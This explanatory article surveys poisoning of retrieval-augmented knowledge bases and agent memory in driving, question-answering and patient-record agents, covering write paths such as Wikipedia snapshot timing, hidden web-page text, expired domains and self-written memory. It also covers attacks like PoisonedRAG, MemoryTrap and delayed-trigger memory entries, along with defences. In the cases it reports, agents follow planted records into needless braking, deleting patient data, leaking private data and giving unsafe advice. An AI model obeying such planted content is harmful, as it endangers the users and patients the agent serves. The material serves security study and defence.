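# Security of retrieval-augmented generation and unverified knowledge bases in driving and healthcare AI agents

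## Retrieval-augmented agents and the three examples

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model uses records fetched from an external store to answer a question or choose an action. The store, or knowledge base, may hold documents, such as encyclopedia passages or hospital guidelines, or past cases that a system handled. Developers use RAG because a model's training data stop at a fixed date and seldom include private records, and because editing a store costs far less than retraining a model. Many AI agents (systems in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through software tools) retrieve records before they act.

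Most of these agents treat what they retrieve as true. For example, a driving agent on a clear road might look up the most similar scene in its store and find a record that pairs such a scene with an abrupt stop. If the language model copies the record, the car brakes for no reason and the traffic behind has to react. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) created this situation in an experiment. They added 20 records to a store of about 23,000 driving experiences and designed them to be retrieved when the agent's input contained a chosen phrase. They did not alter the language model or the sensors. Researchers use the term poisoning for planting records in a knowledge base so that the agent later answers or acts wrongly. An outdated or unsuitable record can do similar damage without an attacker.

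### From stored text to action

The operator starts preparing a knowledge base before anyone asks a question, by splitting the source material into chunks, often about a paragraph long. A whole manual would take up too much of the model's input and match a narrow question poorly. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. An index stores the embeddings and links each one to its original text, which allows a fast search over a very large collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this preparation as one stage of a pipeline from the outside source to the delivered answer, and places attacks and defences along that pipeline.

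When a query arrives, the system embeds it as well. The retriever, the component that ranks stored records by similarity to the current query, then compares the query's numbers with those of each record. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| × |r|)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the two vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Software pastes the text of the k highest-ranked records, the top-k, into the language model's input next to the query. The model then writes either an answer or a command for a tool to execute.

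Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but the arithmetic is the same with two. In this example, the query is "What is the speed limit on Mill Road?" and its embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5. The store holds three records.

| Record | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The speed limit on Mill Road is 50 km/h." (false: the council has lowered it) | (5, 12) | 63 | 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.969 |
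| "Since March, drivers on Mill Road must keep to 30 km/h." (true) | (4, 3) | 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.960 |
| "The library on Mill Road opens at nine." (true, but beside the point) | (12, −5) | 16 | 16 / (5 × 13) = 0.246 |

The false record ranks first because its wording is closer to the question. With k = 1, the model receives only the old limit. With k = 2, it receives both limits, and a gap of 0.009 between the scores is no reason to believe one over the other. The calculation does not use the actual speed limit. A better embedding model would represent the meaning of each sentence more precisely, but its scores still would not show which limit matches the road sign.

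### Documents and experience records

A document contains claims that the model can check against other passages or what it learned in training, although it may fail to do so. An experience record pairs a past situation or request with the action or code that handled it, and the model uses it as an example to imitate. Accuracy is a weaker safeguard for experience records than for documents, because an accurate record can still be a bad example. For instance, a record may correctly state that a driver braked hard at a certain junction but omit the child the driver braked for.

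Similarity ranking also misses more of the content in experience records than in documents. Chen and colleagues describe an agent's store as a set of pairs (k₁, v₁), (k₂, v₂) and so on, where each key k is a past query and each value v is the solution that went with it. The retriever compares the new query only with the keys and returns the values attached to the closest matches. A record with a harmful action therefore ranks exactly as high as one with a good action if both describe the same situation.

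Once in the prompt, such records strongly influence the model's output. Language models learn in training to continue a text in a way that fits what came before. Developers use this in in-context learning, where they place a few worked examples before a new task and the model follows the pattern without retraining. Retrieved experiences serve as such examples, and the memory helps only if the model uses them.

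In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on three agents, including the driving and patient-record agents described below. They found that the more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. They named this the experience-following property. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, and the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

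The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks should have similar answers. In a stronger test on the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved situations the same but replaced the agent's own stored trajectories with the recorded correct ones. The runs that used the agent's own trajectories did worse from the start, so the stored action was shaping the new plan. Some records closely resembled the new task yet produced quite different outputs, so agents tend to follow retrieved records, but how closely they do so varies from record to record.

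Imitation becomes more serious when the agent also writes to its store, called agent memory, because it can then copy its own mistakes. In this study's runs, none of which involved an attacker, the driving agent planned an acceptable path in 40.53% of tests with a small fixed memory of correct cases, but in only 32.48% when it saved every case it handled. The same change lowered the patient-record agent's score from 16.89% to 13.04%. Saving only outputs that matched the known correct answer raised the driving agent's score to 50.94% and the patient-record agent's to 38.86%.

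### Agent-Driver

*A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presented Agent-Driver, a research system in which a language model coordinates the parts of an automated driving system. Neural networks process the sensor data to detect objects, forecast movements, estimate which patches of ground are occupied and locate the lanes. The language model, GPT-3.5 in the original, calls functions from a library of more than 20 to get this information as text, such as a description of the vehicle ahead.

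The system uses the collected description to query a memory with two parts. The commonsense memory holds documents in the sense above, in this case plain-text traffic rules and notes on risky behaviour, which users can freely rewrite. The experience memory holds past scenes together with the trajectory that followed each one. Mao and colleagues filled it from the training portion of nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes recorded on real roads, so human drivers supplied the stored actions. This memory also accepts new demonstrations by expert drivers after setup.

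Retrieval from the experience memory has two stages. First, the retriever compares the present scene with each stored scene using a numerical key built from the car's own state, its goal and its recent path. The score is a weighted sum of the products of query and key, without the normalization by vector length used in cosine similarity. The top-k scenes then go to the language model as text, and the model picks the one that best matches the present scene. This second stage also judges similarity, so it isn't an independent check on the first. It does make an attack somewhat harder, because the model can still choose a genuine record from the shortlist.

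After retrieval, the model lists the objects that matter and their likely effects. It then chooses one of 31 high-level plans. Each plan combines a behaviour, such as a lane change, with a change of speed, except for one that is a plain stop. A version of the model trained on human driving turns the plan into six waypoints covering the next three seconds. A collision check then places the car at each waypoint on the map of occupied ground and bends the path if an obstacle lies within the safety margin. Because the check looks for obstacles, it would not catch a needless stop on an open road.

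On nuScenes, Agent-Driver's planned paths would have led to a collision in 0.21% of cases on average, against 0.31% for UniAD, an earlier conventional system. This test compared the plans with the recorded movements of the driver and surrounding traffic, without using them to steer a car. In the CARLA simulator, where the plans steered a virtual car, Agent-Driver completed more of its routes than any rival, but its overall driving score of 57.33 was below the 64.29 of VAD, another conventional system. Mao and colleagues left real-time operation to future work.

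Other driving agents write their own memories. *AgentsCoDriver* (2024) starts with entries made by hand, then stores its own observations, actions and reasoning as it drives. Researchers were still developing this general design in September 2026. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) combines a layered memory with a library of 27 driving tools. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) keeps short written notes on what the car did over the preceding seconds and why.

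### A ReAct agent on StrategyQA

The question-answering agent in Chen and colleagues' experiments combines ReAct and StrategyQA. ReAct is a way of prompting a model to alternate between written reasoning and commands to tools, such as a search. StrategyQA is a set of questions that need several steps of background knowledge. To answer a question like whether Julius Caesar could have eaten a tomato, the agent has to find out when Caesar lived and when tomatoes reached Europe, and compare the dates.

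The knowledge base holds about 10,000 passages written by Wikipedia's editors and selected by the dataset's makers, and the agent only reads it. Chen and colleagues used a standard retrieval setup with two publicly available embedding models, DPR and REALM, which added the best-matching passages to the prompt for the next step of reasoning. A false passage can introduce an error partway through the reasoning. If it gives a wrong date for the tomato, every later step may be sound and the conclusion still wrong. The agent's final action is an answer, so harm goes further only if a reader acts on that answer or another program takes it as input.

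Wikipedia passages are documents, but the records that Chen and colleagues planted in this store were worked examples with altered conclusions, and the agent's prompt included them as demonstrations. Whether a retrieved text serves as a claim or an example therefore depends partly on how the agent's designers use it.

### EHRAgent

Hospitals keep patient data in large databases of linked tables, and clinicians often need a data engineer to get an unusual question answered. In *EHRAgent*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built an agent that takes such questions in ordinary language and writes the code to answer them. For example, to find the length of a patient's last hospital stay, the agent writes a database command to fetch the admission and discharge times and then a line of Python to subtract one from the other. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes translating clinical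 requests into executable queries as the typical job of patient-record agents.

The agent first writes background notes on which tables are likely to matter. It then retrieves the four stored cases whose questions most resemble the new one, and writes Python code using those cases as examples. A separate program runs the code on the database and returns the result or an error message. If there is an error, the agent uses a second prompt to have the model identify the most probable cause, then tries again, for up to ten rounds.

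Each stored case is an experience record that pairs a question with the code that answered it. Shi and colleagues wrote the first four by hand for each database, and the agent adds its own successful cases as it works. The store is therefore a form of agent memory, and anyone who asks the agent questions has some indirect influence on what goes into it.

The original EHRAgent ranks cases by Levenshtein distance instead of embeddings. This distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into another. "Patient 28020" becomes "patient 28021" with one substitution, so questions that differ only in this number count as nearly identical. That suits the purpose, because the same code with a different number usually answers both. The ranking doesn't take into account the meaning of the questions or the code attached to past ones.

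Shi and colleagues tested the agent with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 580 questions about MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised intensive-care records. The agent answered 58.97% correctly with its memory and 51.73% without it. They also tried letting the agent store every case in which its code ran to completion, whether or not the answer was right. This looser rule raised the share of questions with runnable code from 85.86% to 90.05%, but it lowered the share answered correctly to 53.24%, which removed most of the memory's benefit. The looser rule is more realistic, since a working hospital has no answer key for checking each answer.

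This process ends with code running on patient data. One of the agent's tools executes database commands that the model writes, and it can delete rows as well as count them unless its database account is read-only. *MedAssist*, a later assistant for working with patient records, uses EHRAgent to query internal hospital data.

### Differences between the published and the tested versions

Chen and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both modified these agents before testing them. A result for "EHRAgent" can therefore concern quite different systems.

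| Agent | Study | Records at the start | How the retriever ranks them | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | Mao and colleagues | Scenes from the nuScenes training set | Weighted vector score, then a choice by the language model | 6,019 |
| Agent-Driver | Chen and colleagues | About 23,000 | Embedding models trained on driving data | 250 |
| Agent-Driver | Xiong and colleagues | 180 | Vector similarity, single best match | 2,000 |
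| ReAct on StrategyQA | Chen and colleagues | About 10,000 passages | DPR or REALM embeddings | 229 |
| EHRAgent | Shi and colleagues | 4 | Levenshtein distance between questions | 580 on MIMIC-III |
| EHRAgent | Chen and colleagues | 4, with 700 more added | DPR or REALM embeddings | 100 |
| EHRAgent | Xiong and colleagues | 100 | Cosine similarity of text embeddings | 2,392 |

Store size strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. An agent that holds four cases and retrieves four will show the model all of them, whatever the question. If an attacker adds one record, it reaches the model unless it ranks last of the five. Chen and colleagues enlarged the memory because nearly every attack they tried worked on the small one. They also switched the retriever from edit distance to embeddings, which may have helped their attack. An attack designed to exploit the geometry of embeddings may work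 less well against a retriever that counts character edits, so their results apply to EHRAgent with a substitute retriever and only indirectly to the agent as Shi and colleagues published it.

The tested models are also old. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and none of the four studies in the table tested a model released after 2024. The reported success rates apply only to the models tested. But the ranking step happens before the main language model reads anything, so a more capable model does not by itself keep a false record out of the top-k.

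### What an attacker may want

Xu and colleagues sort attacks on RAG systems by the security property they violate. An attack on integrity makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose. An attack on availability makes it refuse or fail when a legitimate user asks something, for instance because a retrieved text leads the model to decline. An attack on confidentiality extracts protected material from the knowledge base or reveals whether it contains a particular person's record. Their survey includes 64 papers that mainly present attacks. In 42 of these, the attacker plants content before retrieval, and in 16 the attacker extracts private knowledge.

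The following sections mainly cover integrity, meaning wrong outputs and wrong actions. Refusal and leakage come up only where they affect integrity. These categories can overlap in an agent, because a wrong action may destroy or expose data. Chen and colleagues set a different target for each of their agents: a sudden stop for the driving agent, a wrong or unhelpful answer for the question-answering agent, and, for EHRAgent, the deletion of a patient's data, which would also prevent clinicians from looking that patient up.

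## How false records enter a knowledge base

Chen and colleagues added their planted records directly to the store, which assumes an attacker who already has write access. Few outsiders can edit a hospital's case memory or a carmaker's scene library by hand, but many more can write to it indirectly by changing a web page, file or conversation that the store later copies.

| Write path | Who can write | Usual check | How long a false record lasts |
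|---|---|---|---|
| Editable public source, such as Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Volunteers review edits after publication | Often minutes on the live site, but indefinitely in a saved copy |
| Files and web pages | Anyone who can upload a file, send an email or publish a page that the system reads | Login rules and malware scans, which do not test whether a statement is true | Until someone deletes or replaces the record |
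| Content on third parties' servers | Whoever controls the web address at the time of download | A comparison with a stored fingerprint of the original, if the publisher supplies one | Until someone downloads and checks the content again |
| Agent memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose words or files it processes | The agent's own judgement that a case succeeded or a fact is worth keeping | Until the entry expires or someone clears it |

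### Editable public sources

Volunteers often undo malicious edits to Wikipedia within minutes. Developers who need the whole encyclopedia use the snapshots Wikipedia regularly offers, because it forbids automated copying of the live site. If an editor removes a false sentence ten minutes after a snapshot is taken, the sentence remains in that snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated how often an attacker could get false text into a Wikipedia snapshot. Wikipedia takes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month. The process takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a regular order, so an outsider can predict roughly when it will reach a given article. A malicious edit enters the snapshot if it comes before that moment and no editor reverses it first. The researchers combined their timing predictions with 18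 months of edit history, in which about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They conservatively estimated that the attack could succeed for 6.5% of English articles. In the other language editions they examined, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The researchers calculated these figures without editing any articles. They expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on offending IP addresses to keep a real attacker far below these rates. But an attacker with a narrow aim needs to change only a few articles, and can repeat an edit after a volunteer reverses it.

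Carlini and colleagues studied training data, but a knowledge base built from the same Wikipedia snapshots takes in the same false text. A single false passage can matter more in a knowledge base, because a retriever may place it directly in front of the model as the best match for a question, whereas in training it is mixed with billions of other words. An operator can delete the passage only after noticing it. Waiting before finalising a snapshot would help reviewers catch more vandalism first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that giving them one day instead of five minutes would raise the share they catch from 50% to 90%.

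### Files and web pages

Organisations also fill their knowledge bases with manuals, support tickets, shared documents and emails. Login rules limit who can upload files, and malware scanners look for dangerous code, but a false sentence in an ordinary document passes both. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, similarly said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that such an attack may leave no malware, stolen password or compromised account for conventional security tools to find.

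Converting a page to plain text can also remove the clues that a human reader would use. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 article by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, describes a web page with text that a browser does not display. The extraction software discards the layout and passes the visible and hidden text to the model together. Someone who checks the page in a browser sees nothing wrong. In Faizan's example, a travel assistant reads such a page and saves the name of a fake emergency booking provider. When a user asks for help with a cancelled flight a month later, the assistant recommends that provider.

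The hidden text in this example includes an instruction as well as a false claim. Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning text in a model's input that the model follows as if it came from the user or the developer. Descriptions of software tools can also contain injected instructions. An injected instruction usually stops working when the conversation ends, but if it leads the agent to save something, the saved entry remains.

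### Content on other people's servers

Some collections consist only of links, and each user downloads the content from the original servers. Whoever owns a domain at the time of the download controls what the user receives, even if the collection's publisher reviewed the original page. If the owner lets the domain expire, anyone can buy it and replace the content.

Carlini and colleagues examined 13 such collections, most of them of captioned images. Between 0.09% and 6.48% of the content in each came from expired addresses, and an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of any collection for less than $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded the older collections, the researchers bought some of the expired addresses and logged the requests without serving any content. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have altered.

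Buying lapsed web addresses is a less precise way to attack a narrow knowledge base than uploading a file, because the addresses available may have nothing to do with the hospital or road network in question. Renting a hosted database creates a more direct risk, because the host's administrators, and anyone who steals their passwords, may be able to change the records.

A publisher can protect a list of links with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The user's software computes the hash after downloading and rejects a file that does not match. Only two of the 13 collections included hashes when the researchers examined them, and most of the download programs for those two did not check the hashes. Six others added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers.

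Requiring an exact match with the original also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized picture. Of the 3.3 million images listed in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate poisoning in two collections and found none. The closest case was an address whose new owner served advertisements in place of the old images.

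### Memory that the agent writes

An agent with memory decides what to save, so people can influence the store without ever opening it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four write channels in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*:

- explicit writes, where the agent saves something because a message or document asks it to
- policy-driven writes, where the system's standing rules select information to keep
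- compaction, where the agent shortens a long history into a summary
- synthesis of procedures, where the agent turns past tasks into reusable instructions.

Compaction and synthesis make a record's origin especially hard to trace. A summary may combine a sentence from a stranger's email with the user's own statements, and unless the software records where each part came from, a later reader cannot tell them apart. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, called this mixing of trusted and untrusted material "trust laundering".

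How many people can add records also depends on who shares the memory. If each user has a separate memory, an outsider has to get the agent to read a prepared file or page. If a workplace assistant keeps one memory for a whole team, a message from any member can shape its later answers to the others. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted records using only ordinary queries.

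#### How a bad case becomes a stored success

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, describe the learning loop of an agent that, like EHRAgent, saves its successful cases. When the agent produces a solution R to a request q and the system judges the task successful, the system adds the pair (q, R) to the memory M:

M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

A system that saves its own successful runs as examples can save bad ones if its test of success is weak. Suppose a data-analysis agent skips a check on a file's format. The program finishes without errors, partly because the check that might have failed never ran. If the system counts error-free completion as success, it saves the shortcut as a good example. EHRAgent's looser storage rule, which kept every case with runnable code, had the same weakness.

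Srivastava and He measured how often an agent retrieves such shortcuts once they are in its memory. They used the data-analysis agent of MetaGPT, a software framework, with the 2024 model GPT-4o. The memory held 100 sound records and 10 planted ones, which presented unsafe shortcuts as approved practice. For each of 12 ordinary requests, the agent took the top three records by shared words and the top three by embedding similarity, then merged the two lists. Of the 48 records it retrieved in total, 23 (47.9%) were planted, compared with about four expected from random retrieval.

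Merging the lists helped the attack, because a planted record needed a high rank in only one of them. The evidence is limited, because Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the requests, and they tested only 12 requests. The planted cases also bypassed the agent's own test of success, because the agent read a document and ran code inside it that built the whole store at once. The experiment therefore shows how readily an agent retrieves false successes, but not whether its learning loop would accept them. Srivastava and He write in their conclusion that the agent also adopted the shortcuts, but they report measurements only for retrieval.

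*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes something closer to an attack on the loop itself. It targets a defence that learns security rules from the attacks it observes. The attacker exposes the system to a genuine attack, from which the defence learns and saves a faulty rule, so the attacker never has to write to the defence's memory. The rule still blocks the original attack, but it also causes a lasting loss of availability. Checking who wrote the record would not reveal the problem, because the defence wrote it.

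#### Memories that store only selected content

Many newer memory systems extract what seems important from a conversation, rewrite it and discard the rest. This can defeat a crude attack by dropping the planted sentence or changing the phrase that would later retrieve it.

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, a July 2026 study, measured each stage separately. The researchers gave several agents the memory of a simulated five-day working week and then tried to plant false entries. On average, 98% of the attempts got the planted content into memory. Only two agents, Mem0 and ExpeL, stored less than 100%, and both rewrite content before saving it. Retrieval was less certain and depended on the language model. With some models, these two agents retrieved the planted entries in as few as 57% and 65% of cases, so rewriting reduced the attack's success but did not block most planted content. Across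 all agents and models, the attack took effect in about 60% of cases.

An attacker can also design text to survive selection, because a false statement can look as useful as a true one. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) worded false statements so that the memory system would treat them as worth keeping and preserve the parts needed for later retrieval. The attacker could talk to the agent or place content where the agent would read it, but could not edit the memory directly. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases in the most favourable setting, and remained effective when the defender paraphrased the text or filtered out unnatural wording.

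### Errors without an attacker

Honest mistakes also enter through all four paths. A store may keep an outdated speed limit, as in the Mill Road example. A technician may enter the wrong date, or an agent may save a poor solution for reuse, as Xiong and colleagues' agents did when they kept every case.

Outdated records are particularly easy to retrieve because old official documents were written to answer the questions people ask, so they usually cover the right subject in the right vocabulary. An attacker has to guess how people will phrase those questions. A date would help the agent choose between the old version and the new one, but splitting documents into passages often separates a paragraph from the dated title page.

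Withdrawing a document does not necessarily remove it from an agent's store. The system may already have indexed it in chunks, summarised it in agent memory, and created experience records based on its advice. Deleting the source file removes none of these unless the software has tracked where each came from, so a medical paper can stay in an index after its journal retracts it. Habler warns that organisations often mistake an entry's permanence for accuracy, although a stored instruction may be out of date.

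Even accurate memories can create risk as they accumulate. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) covers eight memory designs in simulated office-assistant work and reports that the agents committed more safety violations as their ordinary history grew. A longer history contains more private details and past exceptions, which the agent may retrieve in situations where they do not belong.

### Delayed effects

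The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) uses a simple model to follow a false record over time. An agent works through tasks in separate sessions. When session t ends, the system updates its memory from the previous state and the log of the session, τₜ:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t begins, the system retrieves context cₜ for the user's request xₜ from the memory that the earlier sessions left behind:

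cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

U is whatever the memory system does when it writes, and ρ is its retrieval method. The attacker changes only something the agent observes during one session, such as a web page. If this happens in session 5, the false content enters the log τ₅ and may then enter the memory M₅. It can reach the agent's input in session 6 or session 60, when the attacker is no longer involved. If the agent acts on it, that session's log may produce a second false record, which remains even if someone deletes the first.

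Researchers have built attacks around this delay. In *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants an entry through a single untrusted source, such as an email. The entry has no effect until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as finances, when it leads the agent to leak private data. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines false memories about the user, which an assistant picks up from a document or web page and may recall in several later conversations. The researchers tested recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so work on delayed poisoning is no longer limited to models from 2024.

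To study how the harm develops, Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences, according to the colleague's article, which Stuff republished from The Conversation. They compared four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor triggering could escape tests that judged each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. The danger signs also rose unevenly, and in some sequences the agent's behaviour looked worse, then better, before the attack developed.

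The article names no models and doesn't report how often delayed attacks succeed. Because these attacks are delayed, a tester who shows the agent a suspicious document, sees normal behaviour and ends the session may have stopped before the agent had any reason to retrieve the record. A better test includes later tasks that should make the agent retrieve the record, and a direct check of its memory.

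### Demonstrations and real use

The best-documented demonstration on a commercial product is MemoryTrap, an attack by Cisco researchers on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tested version loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which contains the model's basic instructions. The researchers prepared a software project with a harmful installation script. When a user asked the assistant to set up the project and approved the installation, the script overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer.

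The researchers then asked where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. The assistant recommended putting it directly in the shared source code and gave no security warning. The altered files remained after the computer restarted. In response, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which reduces their influence on the model.

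MemoryTrap required the attacker's code to run on the user's machine, where it could already do a lot of damage. Anthropic treats the machine's user as fully trusted, including any scripts that run on the user's behalf, and holds users responsible for vetting the software they install. The memory files made the bad advice persist across unrelated projects and disguised its source, since it reached users through an assistant they already relied on.

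Forcepoint's August 2026 demonstration is weaker evidence. Faizan published a short program with the travel-assistant example and described the program as a concept. It uses fixed rules, not a language model, to extract the false memory from a page and repeat it to the user. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* named ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot as products under threat, but the program tested none of them.

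Companies have already tried to influence what AI assistants remember outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some buttons offering to summarise a web page with AI opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. The requests came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses promoting themselves. Ready-made software for adding such buttons was freely available.

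Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many changed an assistant's memory or a customer's decision. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. In November 2026, Kasabji told IT Pro that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations came from security researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings, because the companies were advertising rather than breaking into systems. Their method still uses the same write path a criminal would need.

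## Question answering: how planted passages change an answer

A false passage in a knowledge base has no effect until someone asks a question that retrieves it. Even then, the model may answer from another passage or from what it learned in training. Researchers have studied this most closely in question answering, where they can compare the output with a known correct answer.

### The retrieval and generation conditions

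Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, divide the attacker's task into two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the planted passage must rank in the top-k for the question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's chosen answer when it has that passage as context. The attacker tries to maximise the share of questions for which both hold:

success = (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ P)) = Rᵢ]

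M is the number of targeted questions, Qᵢ is one of them, and Rᵢ is the false answer the attacker wants. D is the genuine store, and P is the set of planted passages. E returns the top-k passages from D and P combined. The bracket is 1 when the model's answer equals Rᵢ and 0 otherwise. The retrieval condition concerns E, and the generation condition concerns how the model uses the passages E returns.

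A planted passage can change an answer only if the retriever selects it. The end-to-end success rate of an attack is therefore how often the passage is retrieved multiplied by how often the model then gives the false answer. If a planted passage reaches the model for 60% of questions and misleads it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds for 30% of questions. A defender can lower the success rate by reducing either factor.

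A planted passage must rank high enough to be retrieved and must also mislead the model, and these two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would rank high but give the model no answer to copy. A persuasive false article might mislead the model but rank below genuine passages worded more like the question. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted passage from two parts, one for each condition.

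### Why a large store gives little protection

Five false passages among several million can be enough to change an answer. A planted passage enters the top-k whenever fewer than k other records are more similar to the question, regardless of how many less similar records the store holds.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 passages and someone asks when a local bridge opened. Two genuine passages about the bridge have similarity scores of 0.82 and 0.74, and the rest score below 0.40. An attacker adds five passages that score 0.90, and the system retrieves the top five.

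| Further change to the store | Total passages | Planted passages in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,005 | 5 |
| 999,000 more passages on other subjects, all scoring below 0.40 | 1,000,005 | 5 |
| Four more true passages about the bridge, all scoring 0.93 | 1,009 | 1 |

Making the store about a thousand times larger does not affect whether planted passages are retrieved, but four true passages that closely match the question displace most of them. An operator should therefore check how many such true passages the store holds for a given question. A narrow question may have only one or two.

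### The PoisonedRAG experiments

Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the exact question in advance and can add a few passages to the store, but cannot read the store or query the language model. They tested the attack both without access to the retriever and with a full copy of it, which is realistic when a developer uses a publicly available retriever. The extra access made little difference, so the figures below are for the version without it.

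The researchers used three public collections of questions, each with its own store of passages. Natural Questions contains real Google searches and has about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several passages and has 5.2 million passages. MS-MARCO contains Bing searches and has 8.8 million web passages. From each collection, the researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each question.

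With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and several small open ones, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. An attack counted as successful if the system's response contained the attacker's answer word for word. When the researchers read the responses, they got similar figures, though GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

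Several controls tested whether an attack needs both conditions. The number of planted passages equals the number retrieved, so the middle column shows how much of the model's context the attacker controlled.

| Text planted for each Natural Questions item | Share of the top five | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised only to force an answer | 0% | 2% |
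| A false passage with no part added for retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

The first two rows show that the attack fails when either condition is missing. The third row shows that ordinary false prose still changed most answers without being tuned for the retriever. On HotpotQA, it made up 99% of the top five retrieved passages, and the attack succeeded every time.

As the bridge example suggests, a larger store did not prevent the attack. It still succeeded for 95% of the Natural Questions items when Zou and colleagues repeated the test with 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The system retrieved a planted passage for only three of 1,000 unrelated questions, and none of the answers changed, so an operator who spot-checks random questions would probably notice nothing.

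The researchers tried four simple defences. Rewording the question before retrieval lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because each planted passage had different wording. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, could not separate the planted passages from genuine ones, because GPT-4 had written them in normal prose. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five worked best, because at most a tenth of them were then false, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA.

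The 97% figure comes from a case that strongly favours the attacker. There were five planted passages and the system retrieved only five, so the model usually received no genuine ones. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly. The main model, PaLM 2, is also obsolete because Google has withdrawn it.

Zou and colleagues also tested a ReAct agent, which searches as it reasons. The attack succeeded on 72% of Natural Questions items, 58% of HotpotQA items and 52% of MS-MARCO items. The rates were lower, probably because the agent writes its own search queries, which may differ from the question the attacker prepared for.

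### When genuine passages compete

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Seven of the attacks are designed to make the system give a false answer the attacker has chosen, and the other six to make it refuse to answer. The standard setup retrieves five passages by cosine similarity and uses GPT-4o-mini both to answer and to judge whether an attack succeeded.

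The researchers also tested how far true passages can crowd out false ones. For each of five question collections, they made two enlarged versions of the store, one with five extra correct passages per targeted question and one with 30. In the original Natural Questions store, most questions had only one passage in the top five that supported the right answer, which left plenty of room for planted ones.

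| Attack on Natural Questions | Original store | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction to give the false answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

After five correct passages were added, PoisonedRAG's passages still made up 48% of the top five, but the attack succeeded for only 11% of questions. When the context contained roughly equal numbers of true and false passages, the model usually gave the true answer. CorruptRAG-AK's passages made up 40% of the top five and changed half of the answers. It was more effective because each passage was written to work even as the only false one in the context.

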